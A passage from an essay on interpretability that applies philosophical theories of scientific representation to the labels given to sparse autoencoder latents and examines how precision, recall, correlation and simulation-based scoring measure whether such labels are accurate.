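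This version allows misrepresentation, since a claim of similarity can be false. Giere includes words among the things that scientists use to represent, so we can apply his account to a label. A researcher who stores "soup recipes" beside latent 4,711 proposes that the latent sorts passages roughly as the phrase does. She has represented the latent even though she is wrong. Isomorphism theorists can also allow misrepresentation by requiring only that somebody propose an isomorphism. Goodman and Catherine Elgin's account of representation-as allows it in a similar way, because a symbol can attribute properties to its target that the target lacks.

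Giere's point about purposes applies to labels too. Physicists treat water as a collection of molecules when they study diffusion, and as a continuous fluid when they study its flow through pipes. Similarly, the label "legal contracts" may be close enough for someone who wants to find latents that activate on a law firm's files, but misleading for someone who wants to know how the model tracks numbered clauses.

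But after the repair, similarity explains little about why one thing represents another. The user's intention connects the model with its target, and similarity determines only whether the model is accurate. Giere himself calls similarity perhaps the most important way to use a model as a representation, but probably not the only one. Callender and Cohen suggest in a footnote that, if users decide case by case which similarities matter, their disagreement with Giere is largely about terminology, because it is then mainly stipulation that makes the model represent its target.

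### Inferences that need not reach the truth

In *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, Suárez tries to identify what representation requires beyond stipulation, without requiring accuracy. He proposes two necessary conditions. First, the source must have representational force directed at the target, meaning that it leads a competent and informed user to think of the target. This force depends on how people use the source, so a spiral staircase can represent a spring to one user and the structure of DNA to another. Second, the source must allow such users to draw specific inferences about the target. Suárez offers no sufficient conditions because he doubts that any hold in every case.

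An inference counts as specific only if an arbitrarily chosen sign would not have supported it equally well. An engineer's drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge could serve as an emblem of Edinburgh, but we could learn nothing useful about the city from it as a mere emblem. Suárez also imagines stipulating that a sheet of paper represents the sea and two pens represent ships. By moving the pens, we can infer that the ships' paths may cross and that the ships may collide. If we stipulate instead that the pens represent the sea and the paper represents the ships, we can no longer draw that inference. Both arrangements involve the same kind of stipulation, so stipulation alone can't explain why we learn more from the first.

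The number 4,711 has representational force for anyone with access to the dictionary, but it supports no specific inferences about the latent it labels. A name such as "Seabiscuit" normally supports none either, but Suárez allows exceptions because the choice of a name often reveals something about its bearer. If a laboratory assigned racehorse names in order of birth, giving older horses' names to latents it had examined earlier, a colleague could infer from "Seabiscuit" roughly when somebody had looked at latent 4,711. There is therefore no sharp boundary between a name and an informative representation.

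"Legal contracts" satisfies both conditions, and so does "soup recipes" when it appears as a description in a shared database. Readers can infer from the entry that a recipe for minestrone will activate the latent, and their reasoning is correct even though the conclusion is false. Suárez gives the example of a photograph of himself waving the Union Jack at a parade for the Queen. An informed viewer could correctly infer that he is British, although he is not. For Suárez, an inference is drawn correctly if the reasoning is proper, even if the conclusion is false. He defines a true representation separately, as one that licenses no false conclusions about its target.

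This makes misrepresentation possible, but it also means that Suárez's conditions can distinguish descriptions from arbitrary signs but not good descriptions from bad ones. Suárez also contrasts scientific representation with linguistic reference, which he thinks can be established by stipulation alone. His example is declaring that "Nixon" will name the current US president. A label can serve as a name or as a description, so it falls on both sides of this contrast.

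Suárez's more recent work is closer to Callender and Cohen's view than their debate suggests. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2024 book, *Inference and Representation*, he holds that anything can represent anything else if the relevant social practice allows it. He still denies that a source with no inferential capacity represents its target in the way models do.

Gabriele Contessa objected that Suárez does not explain how a model supports inferences. In 2007 he proposed that a model is an epistemic representation of a target, one that people can use for surrogative reasoning, if and only if a user adopts an interpretation of the model in terms of the target. In the version he develops in most detail, the user takes the model to denote the target, each relevant object in the model to denote one object in the target, and each relevant property or relation in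 the model to denote one of the same type in the target. Someone who takes the dots on an underground railway map as stations and the lines as tracks has such an interpretation, and can use the map to work out where to change trains.

This fits a map much better than it fits a two-word phrase. Contessa's method would work more naturally on a labelled dictionary, where a user can take each entry to denote one latent and the relations between phrases to denote relations between latents. For a single label, the rule that a stored phrase describes what the latent responds to could count as an interpretation in a looser sense. "Seabiscuit" comes with no such rule, so a user who adopted the name would have only denotation.

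Contessa wants inaccurate representations to count as representations, but critics doubt that his conditions allow this. If every relevant property of the model must denote a property that the target really has, a model that attributes to its target a property it lacks has no proper interpretation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this objection depends on a very strict reading. On a looser reading, the user only has to take the model's properties to stand for properties of the target, and can be wrong about whether the target has them. The label "soup recipes" would then still represent latent 4,711, though inaccurately, as it does on Suárez's account.

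### From possible inferences to justified ones

In *Scientific Representation: An Inferentialist-Expressivist Manifesto*, Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) hold that a model represents a target scientifically if and only if it has scientifically justified consequences that answer questions about the target. This requires more than the capacity for inference. They also reverse the usual order of explanation. On their view, a model represents its target because we are entitled to draw inferences from it about the target.

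Their main example is a pair of equations that Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed independently:

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\alpha x-\beta xy,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\delta xy-\gamma y$$

As pure mathematics, the equations imply that x and y stay constant if x = γ/δ and y = α/β, because both right-hand sides are then zero. To draw conclusions about animals, ecologists must interpret the terms. They read x as the number of prey, y as the number of predators, α as the growth rate of the prey, βxy as the losses to predation, δxy as the growth of the predator population, and γ as the rate at which predators die or leave. They can then infer that real predators and prey might settle into a steady balance.

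Khalifa, Millson and Risjord list five things that must be in place before such an inference is justified:

- Relevance: the model, as interpreted, can answer the questions that the scientists are asking.
- Characterization: they have good reasons for interpreting its elements as they do.
- Measurement: where the answer depends on particular values, they have obtained those values by a sound method.
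- Derivation: the result really follows from the model.
- No Defeaters: no further fact refutes the conclusion or undermines the support for it.

This can go wrong, as it did with the Hudson's Bay Company's records of animal pelts. The numbers of lynx and rabbits rose and fell in a cycle of about ten years, much as the equations predict. But some of the rabbit data fitted the equation for predators better than the equation for prey, which would imply that the rabbits were eating the lynx.

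Khalifa, Millson and Risjord also say that writing "rabbit population" beside x does not by itself make x represent any rabbits. By analogy, writing "legal contracts" beside latent 4,711 does not make the latent represent contracts. This point concerns what the latent represents, and the label might still represent the latent. They take it for granted that words can refer to and describe things, and they offer their theory only for scientific models. To apply it to labels, we have to treat the label as the model and the latent as the target.

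The five requirements then translate fairly easily. Researchers want to know which texts activate latent 4,711. They read the label as a description of what the latent responds to, they have recorded its activations on some passages, and they predict from these that it will be active on a new lease. The prediction is justified if nothing defeats it. A label guessed from a glance at two passages would have too little evidence behind it to meet this standard. On this extension of the theory, it would represent nothing until someone gathered more.

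Whether a false label can represent anything is harder to settle. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord say that a model represents its target poorly when few of the conclusions it justifies are true, so justified conclusions can apparently be false. But they also describe a defeater as a fact that refutes a conclusion or undercuts its support. Some fact, noticed or not, always refutes a false conclusion, which suggests that no false conclusion is justified. They accept that there is no sharp line between a bad representation and none at all. "Legal contracts" would probably count as a poor representation of a latent that tracks numbered provisions, because many predictions about contracts would not be defeated. If every prediction from "soup recipes" is defeated, that label is not a representation. The argument from misrepresentation therefore has some force here too, but only for labels that are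 wrong about everything relevant.

A further problem with making tests part of what it takes to represent is that a label can be tested only if it already describes the latent in a particular way. To test the label "legal contracts", researchers run the model on leases and chess regulations and check whether latent 4,711 behaves as described. If the label described nothing before the test, there would be no claim to confirm or refute. Justification therefore looks more like a condition for relying on a label than for the label being about a latent.

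### Does a scientific community have to license the label?

Brandon Boesch argues for a different kind of requirement in *There Is a Special Problem of Scientific Representation* (2017), a reply to Callender and Cohen. He thinks their account can't explain why scientific representation is communal. He contrasts it with reminiscence, in which one thing makes a particular person think of another. If a symbol on your hand reminds you to buy bread, nobody can tell you that you're wrong. But a scientist can't make the Lotka–Volterra equations a scientific representation of genetic drift just by announcing that they represent it, because other scientists' work with the equations also determines what they represent.

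Boesch calls the activities that establish such a connection licensing. They include how scientists construct a model, what they want it to explain, how others receive it, and how people later revise and use it. Volterra, for example, wanted to explain changes in Adriatic fish populations during the First World War, when people fished less and predators became more common. He began with a single species, added others, worked out laws for their interaction, and applied these to the fish. In Boesch's view, this history is part of what makes the equations represent predators and prey, not just part of what makes them useful.

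Boesch then imagines that Lotka and Volterra had drawn a five-pointed star and stipulated that it represented predators and prey. He says the star would not be a scientific representation at all, not even a poor one. Callender and Cohen would presumably reply that it does represent them, but that scientists would have no use for it. The example is unlikely to persuade anyone who doesn't already share Boesch's view, because it relies on our sense of what counts as a "scientific representation", which is what the two sides disagree about.

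The example of genetic drift is stronger, because one person cannot override an established use of the equations, or of a label in a shared dictionary. If researchers generate a million labels with a method they designed to find out what latents respond to, and colleagues use the labels for that purpose, this history plausibly licenses all of them, including the false and untested ones. But one person cannot change what a street name refers to either, so the communal aspect is not special to science. Boesch finds licensing in art too, but argues that science needs its own account because its aims, and therefore its licensing activities, are different. That may be a good reason to study scientific practice closely, but it does not establish that representation is a different relation in science.

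### Is inference only a matter of usefulness?

Callender and Cohen treat the capacity for inference as a practical advantage, so they can accept almost everything their critics say about how people learn from models. They say a drawing that preserved none of the relations between a bridge's parts would be useless to an engineer but would still represent the bridge. On their view, then, philosophers do not need to choose between similarity, isomorphism and inference.

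This reply works for names, since people can use the number 4,711 to refer to a latent without learning anything about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises that it is fair to ask how people reason from models to their targets, even if we treat that question as part of pragmatics. But an account of reference isn't false just because it leaves that question open.

Descriptions are different, because supporting inferences is essential to them, not just a practical advantage. Anyone who understands the entry "latent 4,711 responds to soup recipes" must be able to form some expectation about how the latent will behave on a soup recipe. An entry that supported no expectations would not describe what the latent responds to.

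However, the objection about the salt shaker succeeds only against a stipulation that attaches a sign to a thing and says nothing more. The lantern code and the rule for reading the database are stipulations too, and both support inferences. We also can't tell from the link between description and inference which explains the other. Khalifa, Millson and Risjord start with the inferences, whereas Callender and Cohen would say we can draw them because the entry has inherited its content from people's thoughts.

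Callender and Cohen charge that rival conditions are either vacuous or too demanding, and they are right about some of them. Unrestricted similarity and the isomorphism of a single phrase with a single latent are vacuous because they exclude nothing. Relevant similarity is too demanding because it excludes false labels. Requiring justified inferences is also too demanding if the question is whether an untested label is about its latent. The charge is weaker against Suárez. He requires specific inferences, which excludes most arbitrary names but admits false and untested descriptions, and that is roughly where we would want to draw the line for descriptions. His account leaves open where the inferences come from, though for labels much of the answer comes from the ordinary meaning of the words and the rule of the database.

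The accounts differ on which labels represent a latent. Suppose latent 4,711 responds to numbered provisions. "Seabiscuit" is an arbitrary name for it, and "soup recipes" is a false description in a shared database. "Numbered provisions" is a true description, which the table lists twice, first as an untested guess and then after researchers have tested it on new text. Most of these philosophers were writing about models, so the table extends their views to labels. "Yes" means that the label represents the latent, accurately or not.

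| Account | Arbitrary name | False description | Untested description | True and tested description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stipulation (Callender and Cohen) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relevant similarity alone | No | No | Yes, if true | Yes |
| Isomorphism alone, for a single label | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially | Yes, trivially |
| Similarity that a user proposes (Giere) | No, if nobody proposes a similarity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
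| Force and inferential capacity (Suárez) | No, unless the name is informative | Meets both necessary conditions | Meets both necessary conditions | Meets both necessary conditions |
| Interpretation (Contessa) | No | Yes on a loose reading, no on a strict one | Yes | Yes |
| Justified consequences (Khalifa, Millson and Risjord) | No | Poor at best, and none if every inference is defeated | Not until the inferences are justified | Yes |
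| Licensing (Boesch) | No, like the star | Yes, if the practice licenses it | Yes, if the practice licenses it | Yes, if the practice licenses it |

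## What does a descriptive label claim, and what would make the claim true?

On most of the accounts that cover descriptions, a false description can still represent its latent, but these accounts don't specify when a description is false. Before we can judge whether "legal contracts" describes latent 4,711 correctly, we need to know what someone who applies the phrase is saying about the latent. Goodman and Elgin's theory of representation-as helps separate the parts of that question.

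### Portraying a latent as something

A caricature of Winston Churchill as a bulldog denotes Churchill, although it is a bulldog-picture. Goodman and Elgin add exemplification to explain how a viewer could learn something about Churchill from it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an object exemplifies a property if it has the property and refers to it. A chip of paint on a manufacturer's card exemplifies its colour, because it has that colour and serves as a sample of it. The card is also rectangular, but it is not a sample of rectangularity. The caricature exemplifies properties we associate with bulldogs, such as stubbornness, and imputes them to Churchill, meaning it presents them as his.

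Roman Frigg and James Nguyen developed this into an account of scientific models in 2016. They treat a model as an object together with an interpretation. The Phillips–Newlyn machine, for example, is a system of pipes and tanks that models an economy, and its interpretation equates a litre of water with a certain amount of money. Frigg and Nguyen call their account DEKI, after the four conditions a model must meet to represent a target as being a certain way:

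1. Denotation: the model denotes the target.
2. Exemplification: the model, under its interpretation, exemplifies certain properties.
3. Key: a key pairs these properties with the properties to attribute to the target, which may be the same ones or different ones.
4. Imputation: the model imputes at least one of the properties from the key to the target.

The key on a map of the London Underground pairs colours with train lines, so red identifies the Central line rather than describing its colour. A representation is accurate if its target has the properties that the representation attributes to it.

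Exemplification is the only difficulty for a label. The phrase "legal contracts" is not a contract, so it can't be a sample of one. It is in English and two words long, but nobody wants to attribute those properties to latent 4,711. Frigg and Nguyen might reply that the water in the machine isn't money either, and that the phrase could exemplify being a contract under an interpretation. But the machine has behaviour of its own, so its users can open a valve and learn something they didn't expect. The phrase has only the meaning English speakers have given it, and calling this exemplification adds nothing to saying that the words mean contracts.

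The passages that activate the latent are better candidates. A researcher might be shown a lease as a sample of what activates latent 4,711. The lease is a contract, but it is also in English, divided into numbered clauses, and full of words like "hereby". Customers know to look at the colour of a paint chip and ignore its shape, but the researcher can't tell from the lease alone which of its properties matters. The label specifies which one by naming it.

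A label therefore depends mainly on denotation, the key and imputation. The number 4,711 fixes which latent the phrase denotes. The rule that a stored phrase describes what its latent responds to can serve as the key, since it pairs the property of being a contract with the property of being active on contracts. Whoever publishes the entry then imputes the second property to latent 4,711.

### Finding a latent with a false description

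A description can pick something out even when it is false of that thing. Donnellan (1966), in *Reference and definite descriptions*, distinguished two ways of using a phrase such as "the man drinking a martini". In the referential use, a guest at a party sees a man with a martini glass and asks who the man drinking a martini is. The guest has asked about that man even if the glass contains water. In the attributive use, the chairman of a teetotallers' society hears that somebody at its party is drinking a martini and asks the same question. He wants to know about whoever fits the description, so if everybody is drinking water, he has asked about no one.

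The same sentence can use a label to name a particular latent or to describe the latent wanted. Colleagues who all know the entry for latent 4,711 can say "Switch off the legal-contracts latent" and mean that one, whatever it responds to. An engineer who is new to the dictionary might use the same words to ask for whichever latent responds to legal contracts. She could end up with the wrong latent, and there might be no latent that fits her description, or several.

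Saul Kripke replied to Donnellan by separating what a speaker refers to from what the speaker's words refer to. On his view, the colleagues refer to latent 4,711 even if their words, taken strictly, do not. Leth (2020), in *Speaker's Referent and Semantic Referent in Interpretive Interaction*, argues that what the words refer to has no use as a notion in conversation, because hearers are always concerned with what the speaker is referring to. That seems less true of a published dictionary, whose readers usually have only the words. On either view, people's success in using a label to find the right latent is no evidence that the label describes it correctly.

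Computer scientists have had a similar problem with names they chose themselves. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), McDermott criticized researchers who gave parts of their programs names such as "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL". He wrote that a researcher who calls the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" until proven innocent, and may mislead himself most of all. He recommended calling the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding. According to the note *wishful mnemonics* (2023), Melanie Mitchell later used his phrase for such names, "wishful mnemonics", as the title of one of the fallacies she finds in thinking about AI.

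The number 4,711 can serve as a neutral name, like McDermott's "G0034". Labels have one advantage over the names in McDermott's examples, because researchers usually choose them after seeing some of the latent's behaviour rather than before the program has done anything. But the evidence may support much less than the label implies. Twenty passages can show that latent 4,711 is active on some contracts. If a researcher then writes that the model "recognises a contract" when the latent is active, she should check whether the evidence would still persuade her if she replaced that phrase with "latent 4,711 exceeds zero".

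### Five claims in one phrase

Different keys turn the same phrase into different claims. Someone who labels latent 4,711 "legal contracts" could mean any of the following, each with its own accuracy condition:

- The latent fires when the text is a contract. This is true if it is active on all contracts, or on a large enough share of them.
- The latent fires only when the text is a contract. This is true if all, or nearly all, of the texts that activate it are contracts.
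- The latent fires more strongly the more contract-like the text is. This is true if its activation rises with the degree to which a text is a contract.
- The latent promotes contracts in the output. This is true if raising its activation, with the input unchanged, makes the model more likely to write contracts.
- The model uses the latent to represent contracts. This is true if the latent carries information about whether a text is a contract and plays the right part in how the model processes that information.

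A latent that is active on every text fires on every contract, but also on everything else. A latent that is active only on one lease fires only on contracts, but it misses nearly all of them. The graded claim, that the latent is more active the more contract-like a text is, needs a scale of how contract-like texts are. Some labels may have no sensible scale. For example, it's hard to say whether a lease is more of a contract than a software licence.

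Lamsiyah and colleagues distinguish input-oriented descriptions, which predict what activates a latent, from output-oriented ones, which predict what it contributes to the text the model generates. For example, a latent could be active throughout contracts but mainly make the model more likely to end a sentence. The label "legal contracts" would then describe its input correctly but not its output. Experiments that change the latent can test whether a label describes the output correctly.

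The claim that the model uses the latent to represent contracts is the most demanding. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts three criteria from Harding for when a pattern of activations h represents a property Z. First, the mutual information I(h; Z), which measures how much knowing h reduces uncertainty about Z, must be high enough for researchers to train a classifier that reads Z from h. Second, the model must use this information, so that removing it makes the model do worse at its task. Third, misrepresentation must be possible. For example, if researchers copy the relevant activations from a contract into the model's processing of a recipe, the model should become more likely to treat the recipe as a contract.

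Meeting these criteria doesn't guarantee that the latent fires on contracts. A latent that fires on everything except contracts has the same mutual information with them as one that fires on all contracts and nothing else, and the model could use either. Conversely, a latent could fire on all and only the contracts in a sample without the model using it.

A successful intervention may not show how the model normally works either. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a small example based on work by Makelov and others. A model has three internal numbers, and its output is the sum of the second and third. On input A they are (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1, and on input B they are (0, 0, 0), so the output is 0. The third number causes this difference, because the first has no effect on the output and the second is normally zero. A researcher then copies A's component along the direction (1, 1, 0) into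 B, which gives (1, 1, 0) and raises the output to 1. She could conclude that this direction is what distinguishes A from B for the model, but the intervention raised the output by changing the second number and left the third unchanged.

Even the simpler claims must allow some exceptions, so we need to count them. "Dogs bark" is true although some dogs never do, and people seem to read labels in much the same way. If "fires when the text is a contract" meant every contract, a single lease on which the feature didn't fire would make the label false, and hardly any label would be correct.

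### Counting hits and misses

For the claims about when a latent fires, we can treat the label as a prediction. Wherever the label fits a snippet of text, it predicts that the latent will be active, and wherever it doesn't fit, it predicts that the latent will be silent. Let TP (true positives) be the number of snippets that the label fits and the latent fires on, FP (false positives) the number that the label fits but the latent is silent on, and FN (false negatives) the number that the latent fires on but the label doesn't fit. Then

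$$\text{precision}=\frac{TP}{TP+FP},\qquad \text{recall}=\frac{TP}{TP+FN},\qquad F_1=\frac{2\cdot\text{precision}\cdot\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

Precision measures how far it is true that the latent fires when the text is a contract. Recall measures how far it is true that it fires only then. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are. (If we thought of the latent as a detector of contracts instead of the label as a predictor of the latent, precision and recall would swap places.)

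Suppose researchers run the model on 10,000 snippets of ordinary text, and latent 4,711 is active somewhere in 100 of them. A reader who can't see the activations judges that the label "legal contracts" fits 90 of the 10,000. The latent is active in 60 of these 90, so the label's precision is 60/90, or 0.67. Its recall is 60/100, or 0.60, and its F1 is 0.63.

The 40 snippets that activate the latent without being contracts include court orders, proclamations and letters of resignation. The 30 contracts that do not activate it are mostly in plain modern English. Somebody looking at these errors notices the word "hereby" and tries "the word hereby" as a new label. It fits 105 snippets, and the latent fires on 98 of them, so its precision is 0.93, its recall 0.98 and its F1 0.96. The original label had some basis, since contracts are much more likely than other texts to contain "hereby", but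 it named the wrong property of the leases.

We could also measure the correlation between the label and the latent. Let aᵢ be the latent's activation on snippet i, and let cᵢ be 1 if the label fits that snippet and 0 if it doesn't. Over N snippets, with means ā and c̄ and standard deviations σ, the correlation is

$$r=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)}{\sigma_a\,\sigma_c}$$

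If we record only whether the latent fires, so that aᵢ is also 0 or 1, r is 0.63 for "legal contracts" and 0.96 for "the word hereby", almost the same as F1. With the full activations, r also depends on how strongly the latent fires. But r still doesn't test the claim that the latent fires more strongly on more contract-like texts, because cᵢ is the same for every contract. To test that, someone would have to rate how contract-like each snippet is.

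A label's accuracy also depends on whether we check it against whole snippets or single tokens. In the lease where latent 4,711 reached 7.2 on "indemnify", the sentence might have been "The tenant hereby agrees to indemnify the landlord". The label would be correct for the snippet, which contains "hereby". At the token level, the label would predict activity on "hereby", but the peak would come three words later. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) list the choice of unit as one of four choices behind any score for a label, along with the metric, the texts, and who or what decides where the label fits.

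### How a balanced test hides false positives

Most latents are silent on nearly all text, so a random sample contains few examples of them firing. A balanced set of active and silent snippets contains more, but it can overstate a label's precision. Suppose "legal contracts" is tested on 50 snippets on which latent 4,711 fires and 50 random ones on which it is silent. The label's recall is 0.60, so it will fit 30 of the 50 active snippets on average. Only 30 of the 9,900 silent snippets are contracts, so a random 50 will contain 0.15 on average. The measured precision therefore rises from 0.67 to about 0.99. In roughly six out of seven such tests, the silent half contains no contracts, and the label seems to have perfect precision.

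The effect is worse for labels that are too general. For example, "formal documents" might fit 1,000 of the 10,000 snippets, including all 100 on which the latent fires.

| Label | Snippets it fits | Latent fires on | Precision | Recall | F1 | Precision, balanced test | F1, balanced test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "legal contracts" | 90 | 60 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| "the word hereby" | 105 | 98 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
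| "formal documents" | 1,000 | 100 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

On the full sample, "formal documents" is by far the worst of the three labels, because the latent does not activate on nine out of ten of the snippets the label fits. On the balanced test, the same label easily outscores "legal contracts". Choosing labels by their balanced scores would therefore tend to favor vague ones.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring labels for this kind of bias. They took the correct label for a unit and changed the record of which inputs it fits. One test removed half of those inputs at random, to imitate a label that is too specific. The other added as many wrong inputs as there were right ones, to imitate a label that is too general. A reliable score should fall in both tests. F1, correlation and three other metrics passed. Precision often failed to fall when inputs were removed,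 and recall never fell when wrong ones were added. Accuracy, the share of all predictions that are correct, failed both tests. In the earlier example, where almost no passage was a soup recipe or activated the latent, "soup recipes" scored 99.8 per cent for accuracy.

The scores failed mainly because some units were rarely active. For units active on more than a tenth of the inputs, nearly every score could detect the extra wrong inputs, but for rarer units many scores hardly changed. This particularly affects SAEs, because their training encourages latents to activate rarely. The way researchers choose the texts can also make a good metric unreliable. When Oikarinen and colleagues computed the correlation on 25 of the most strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones, adding wrong inputs lowered it for only about 60 per cent of units, compared with over 99 per cent when they sampled evenly.

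Two other common tests each cover only half of the question. Showing people the texts that activate a latent most strongly and asking whether the label fits them measures recall on those texts, so a label as broad as "formal documents" would score perfectly. Asking a language model to write new contracts and checking whether the latent fires on them measures precision, but it would miss the court orders. To find false positives without reading thousands of snippets that don't activate the latent, researchers can search for texts that the label fits and count how many fail to activate it.

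### How good is the evidence for a label?

A score on 10,000 snippets is still only evidence about how the latent behaves on other text. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence that studies of SAEs offer, with separate standards for separate claims:

| Claim | Weak evidence | Moderate evidence | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the latent | A few selected texts that activate it | Correct predictions on new texts, both active and silent | Tests with difficult near misses and counterexamples, which also tell the latent apart from similar ones |
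| The latent predicts or diagnoses something | A correlation in the training data | Good predictions on new data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalization and calibration, with equal supervision and checks for confounding and leaked data |
| The latent has a role in the mechanism | Latents active together, or changes in behaviour without adequate controls | A targeted intervention with the predicted effect | Changes of meaning, controls for reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
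| The latent can control a task | A few selected successes | Improvement over a baseline, with a check on other abilities | Fairly matched baselines, with tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

The twenty passages behind "legal contracts" are weak evidence by this standard. The 10,000 snippets are moderate evidence about what the latent responds to, as long as they don't include the twenty passages. However good the score, the snippets provide no evidence about the latent's role in the mechanism, because nobody has intervened on the network. The grades measure how strong the evidence is, not whether the label is right. For example, the snippets are fairly good evidence that "legal contracts" is a mediocre description.

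The label "the word hereby" has an F1 of 0.96 on the snippets, but it could still be wrong. People often use "hereby" when they do something by saying that they do it, as in "I hereby resign". Perhaps the latent responds to statements of this kind, which philosophers call performative, rather than to the word itself. Researchers could test this with a dictionary entry that explains the word "hereby" and a promise that doesn't contain it. If the latent activates on the promise but not on the entry, the label is wrong. They could start with the two snippets in the sample that activated the latent without containing "hereby".

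Lamsiyah and colleagues also ask for evidence that a description doesn't fit other latents equally well. This matters most to the engineer who uses "the latent that responds to legal contracts" attributively, because she assumes that only one latent fits the phrase. If five do, the phrase might be true of latent 4,711, but she couldn't tell from it which latent to switch off.

### How accurate is accurate enough?

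We can't tell from these numbers whether an F1 of 0.63 is good enough. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that we should judge models by whether they are adequate for particular purposes, in either of two senses. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it then achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if uses of that type are very likely to achieve the purpose. If a model leads a climate scientist to the correct cause of recent warming, it is adequate in that instance, even if the same method would often mislead her about other changes in the climate. Forecasters who use a model to predict dangerous storm surges need it to be adequate for that type of use.

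The same label, with the same F1, can be good for one purpose and poor for another. Suppose a researcher wants to show visitors latent 4,711 firing and uses the label "legal contracts" to choose a text. If she picks a lease that happens to contain "hereby", the label is adequate in that instance. But if she gives the demonstration every week with a new contract, it will fail about one time in three. The label works better if she wants texts that leave the latent silent. The latent fires on only 40 of the 9,910 snippets that the label doesn't fit, so if she chooses texts that aren't contracts, she will be wrong about 0.4 per cent of the time.

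For Parker, adequacy depends jointly on the target, the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal. A label's adequacy varies with all of these. A lawyer may count a bus ticket as a contract when an engineer wouldn't, so they will make different predictions from the same label. Even the label "the word hereby" would be of little use for finding texts that activate the feature at a law firm that had removed the word from all its documents.

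Ayonrinde and Jaburi likewise hold that how exact an explanation should be depends on what it is for. Guaranteeing the behaviour of a safety-critical system requires a more exact explanation than monitoring a model or steering it roughly.

Adequacy is different from accuracy, though. Parker notes that modellers sometimes misrepresent a target on purpose, for example by leaving out a known cause to see how much it contributes. A false label can also be adequate, as "legal contracts" is for finding texts that don't activate the latent, and a true label such as "sometimes fires on English text" can be useless. A person's purpose can determine which of the five claims matters and how many exceptions are acceptable, but it doesn't affect how many contracts activate latent 4,711.

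Judging labels by their purpose is harder when the people who make them don't know who will use them. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that separating the people who generate data from those who use them can keep adequacy for purpose from being a good standard of evaluation. Published dictionaries of labels seem to involve the same separation. Their makers can't check each label against every future use, but they can say which claim the labels are meant to make and publish each label's precision and recall on a stated sample of text. A user who needs to know whether a lease will activate latent 4,711 could then see that it does so only two times in three.

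## How well do human and automated labels predict when a feature is active?

In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, checking each latent's label against 10,000 snippets would take more than 160 million judgements about whether a label fits. Researchers therefore write each label from a few examples and test it on a few more, increasingly using language models for both. A label's score then depends on how they choose the examples as well as on the label.

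### Reading the strongest examples

A person who labels latent 4,711 first runs the model over a large collection of text and records the latent's activation on every token. She sorts the passages by their highest activation, reads the top twenty, and looks at the words on which the latent peaked. Then she writes down what the passages have in common. A careful labeller would also guess which other texts should activate the latent and check whether they do, but the procedure doesn't require this.

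The snippets that activate a latent most strongly may differ from the others on which it fires. In the sample of 10,000 snippets, latent 4,711 fired on 100, of which 60 were contracts. If contracts produce the highest activations, the top twenty could all be contracts. The label "legal contracts" would then fit every example the labeller saw, but only 40 of the other 80. She would also miss any contracts on which the latent did not fire, because the top twenty includes only the snippets with the highest activations.

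The cases where a label wrongly predicts a feature's activity can follow a pattern. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that might fail to fire on "short" or "small" because other latents fire on them instead. Someone who read only the examples that activate the latent most strongly would label it "starts with S" and have no reason to suspect exceptions.

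Explanations also depend on the data in which researchers look for the top activations, a finding that *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) cites from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021). If a second labeller searched a newspaper archive for the strongest examples of latent 4,711, she might find proclamations and letters of resignation, and write "official announcements". Both labellers would have read their examples correctly, but each would have described only the part of the latent's behaviour that appeared in her own texts.

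### Simulating the activations

In 2023 a team at OpenAI handed the whole job to a language model. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the first part of the method in their notes for a class. In full, it goes as follows:

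1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on some text and record the neuron's activation on each token.
2. An explainer model reads some of these tokens with their activations and writes a short phrase for what the neuron fires on.
3. A simulator model reads only the phrase and some text, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
4. The researchers compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations over all the tokens together.

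Suppose the sentence about the tenant gives these values for latent 4,711, and that a simulator makes the following predictions from two different labels:

| | The | tenant | hereby | agrees | to | indemnify | the | landlord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "legal contracts" | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted from "the word hereby" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

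The correlation is 0.66 for "legal contracts" and 0.27 for "the word hereby". "The word hereby" was a much better label on whole snippets, but in this sentence it predicts all the activity on the wrong word.

Multiplying every prediction by ten would leave both correlations unchanged, so the simulator only has to predict where the latent is more active and where it is less active, not how large the activations are. Of the five claims a label can make, simulation therefore comes closest to testing, token by token, the graded one, that the latent fires more strongly the better the label fits.

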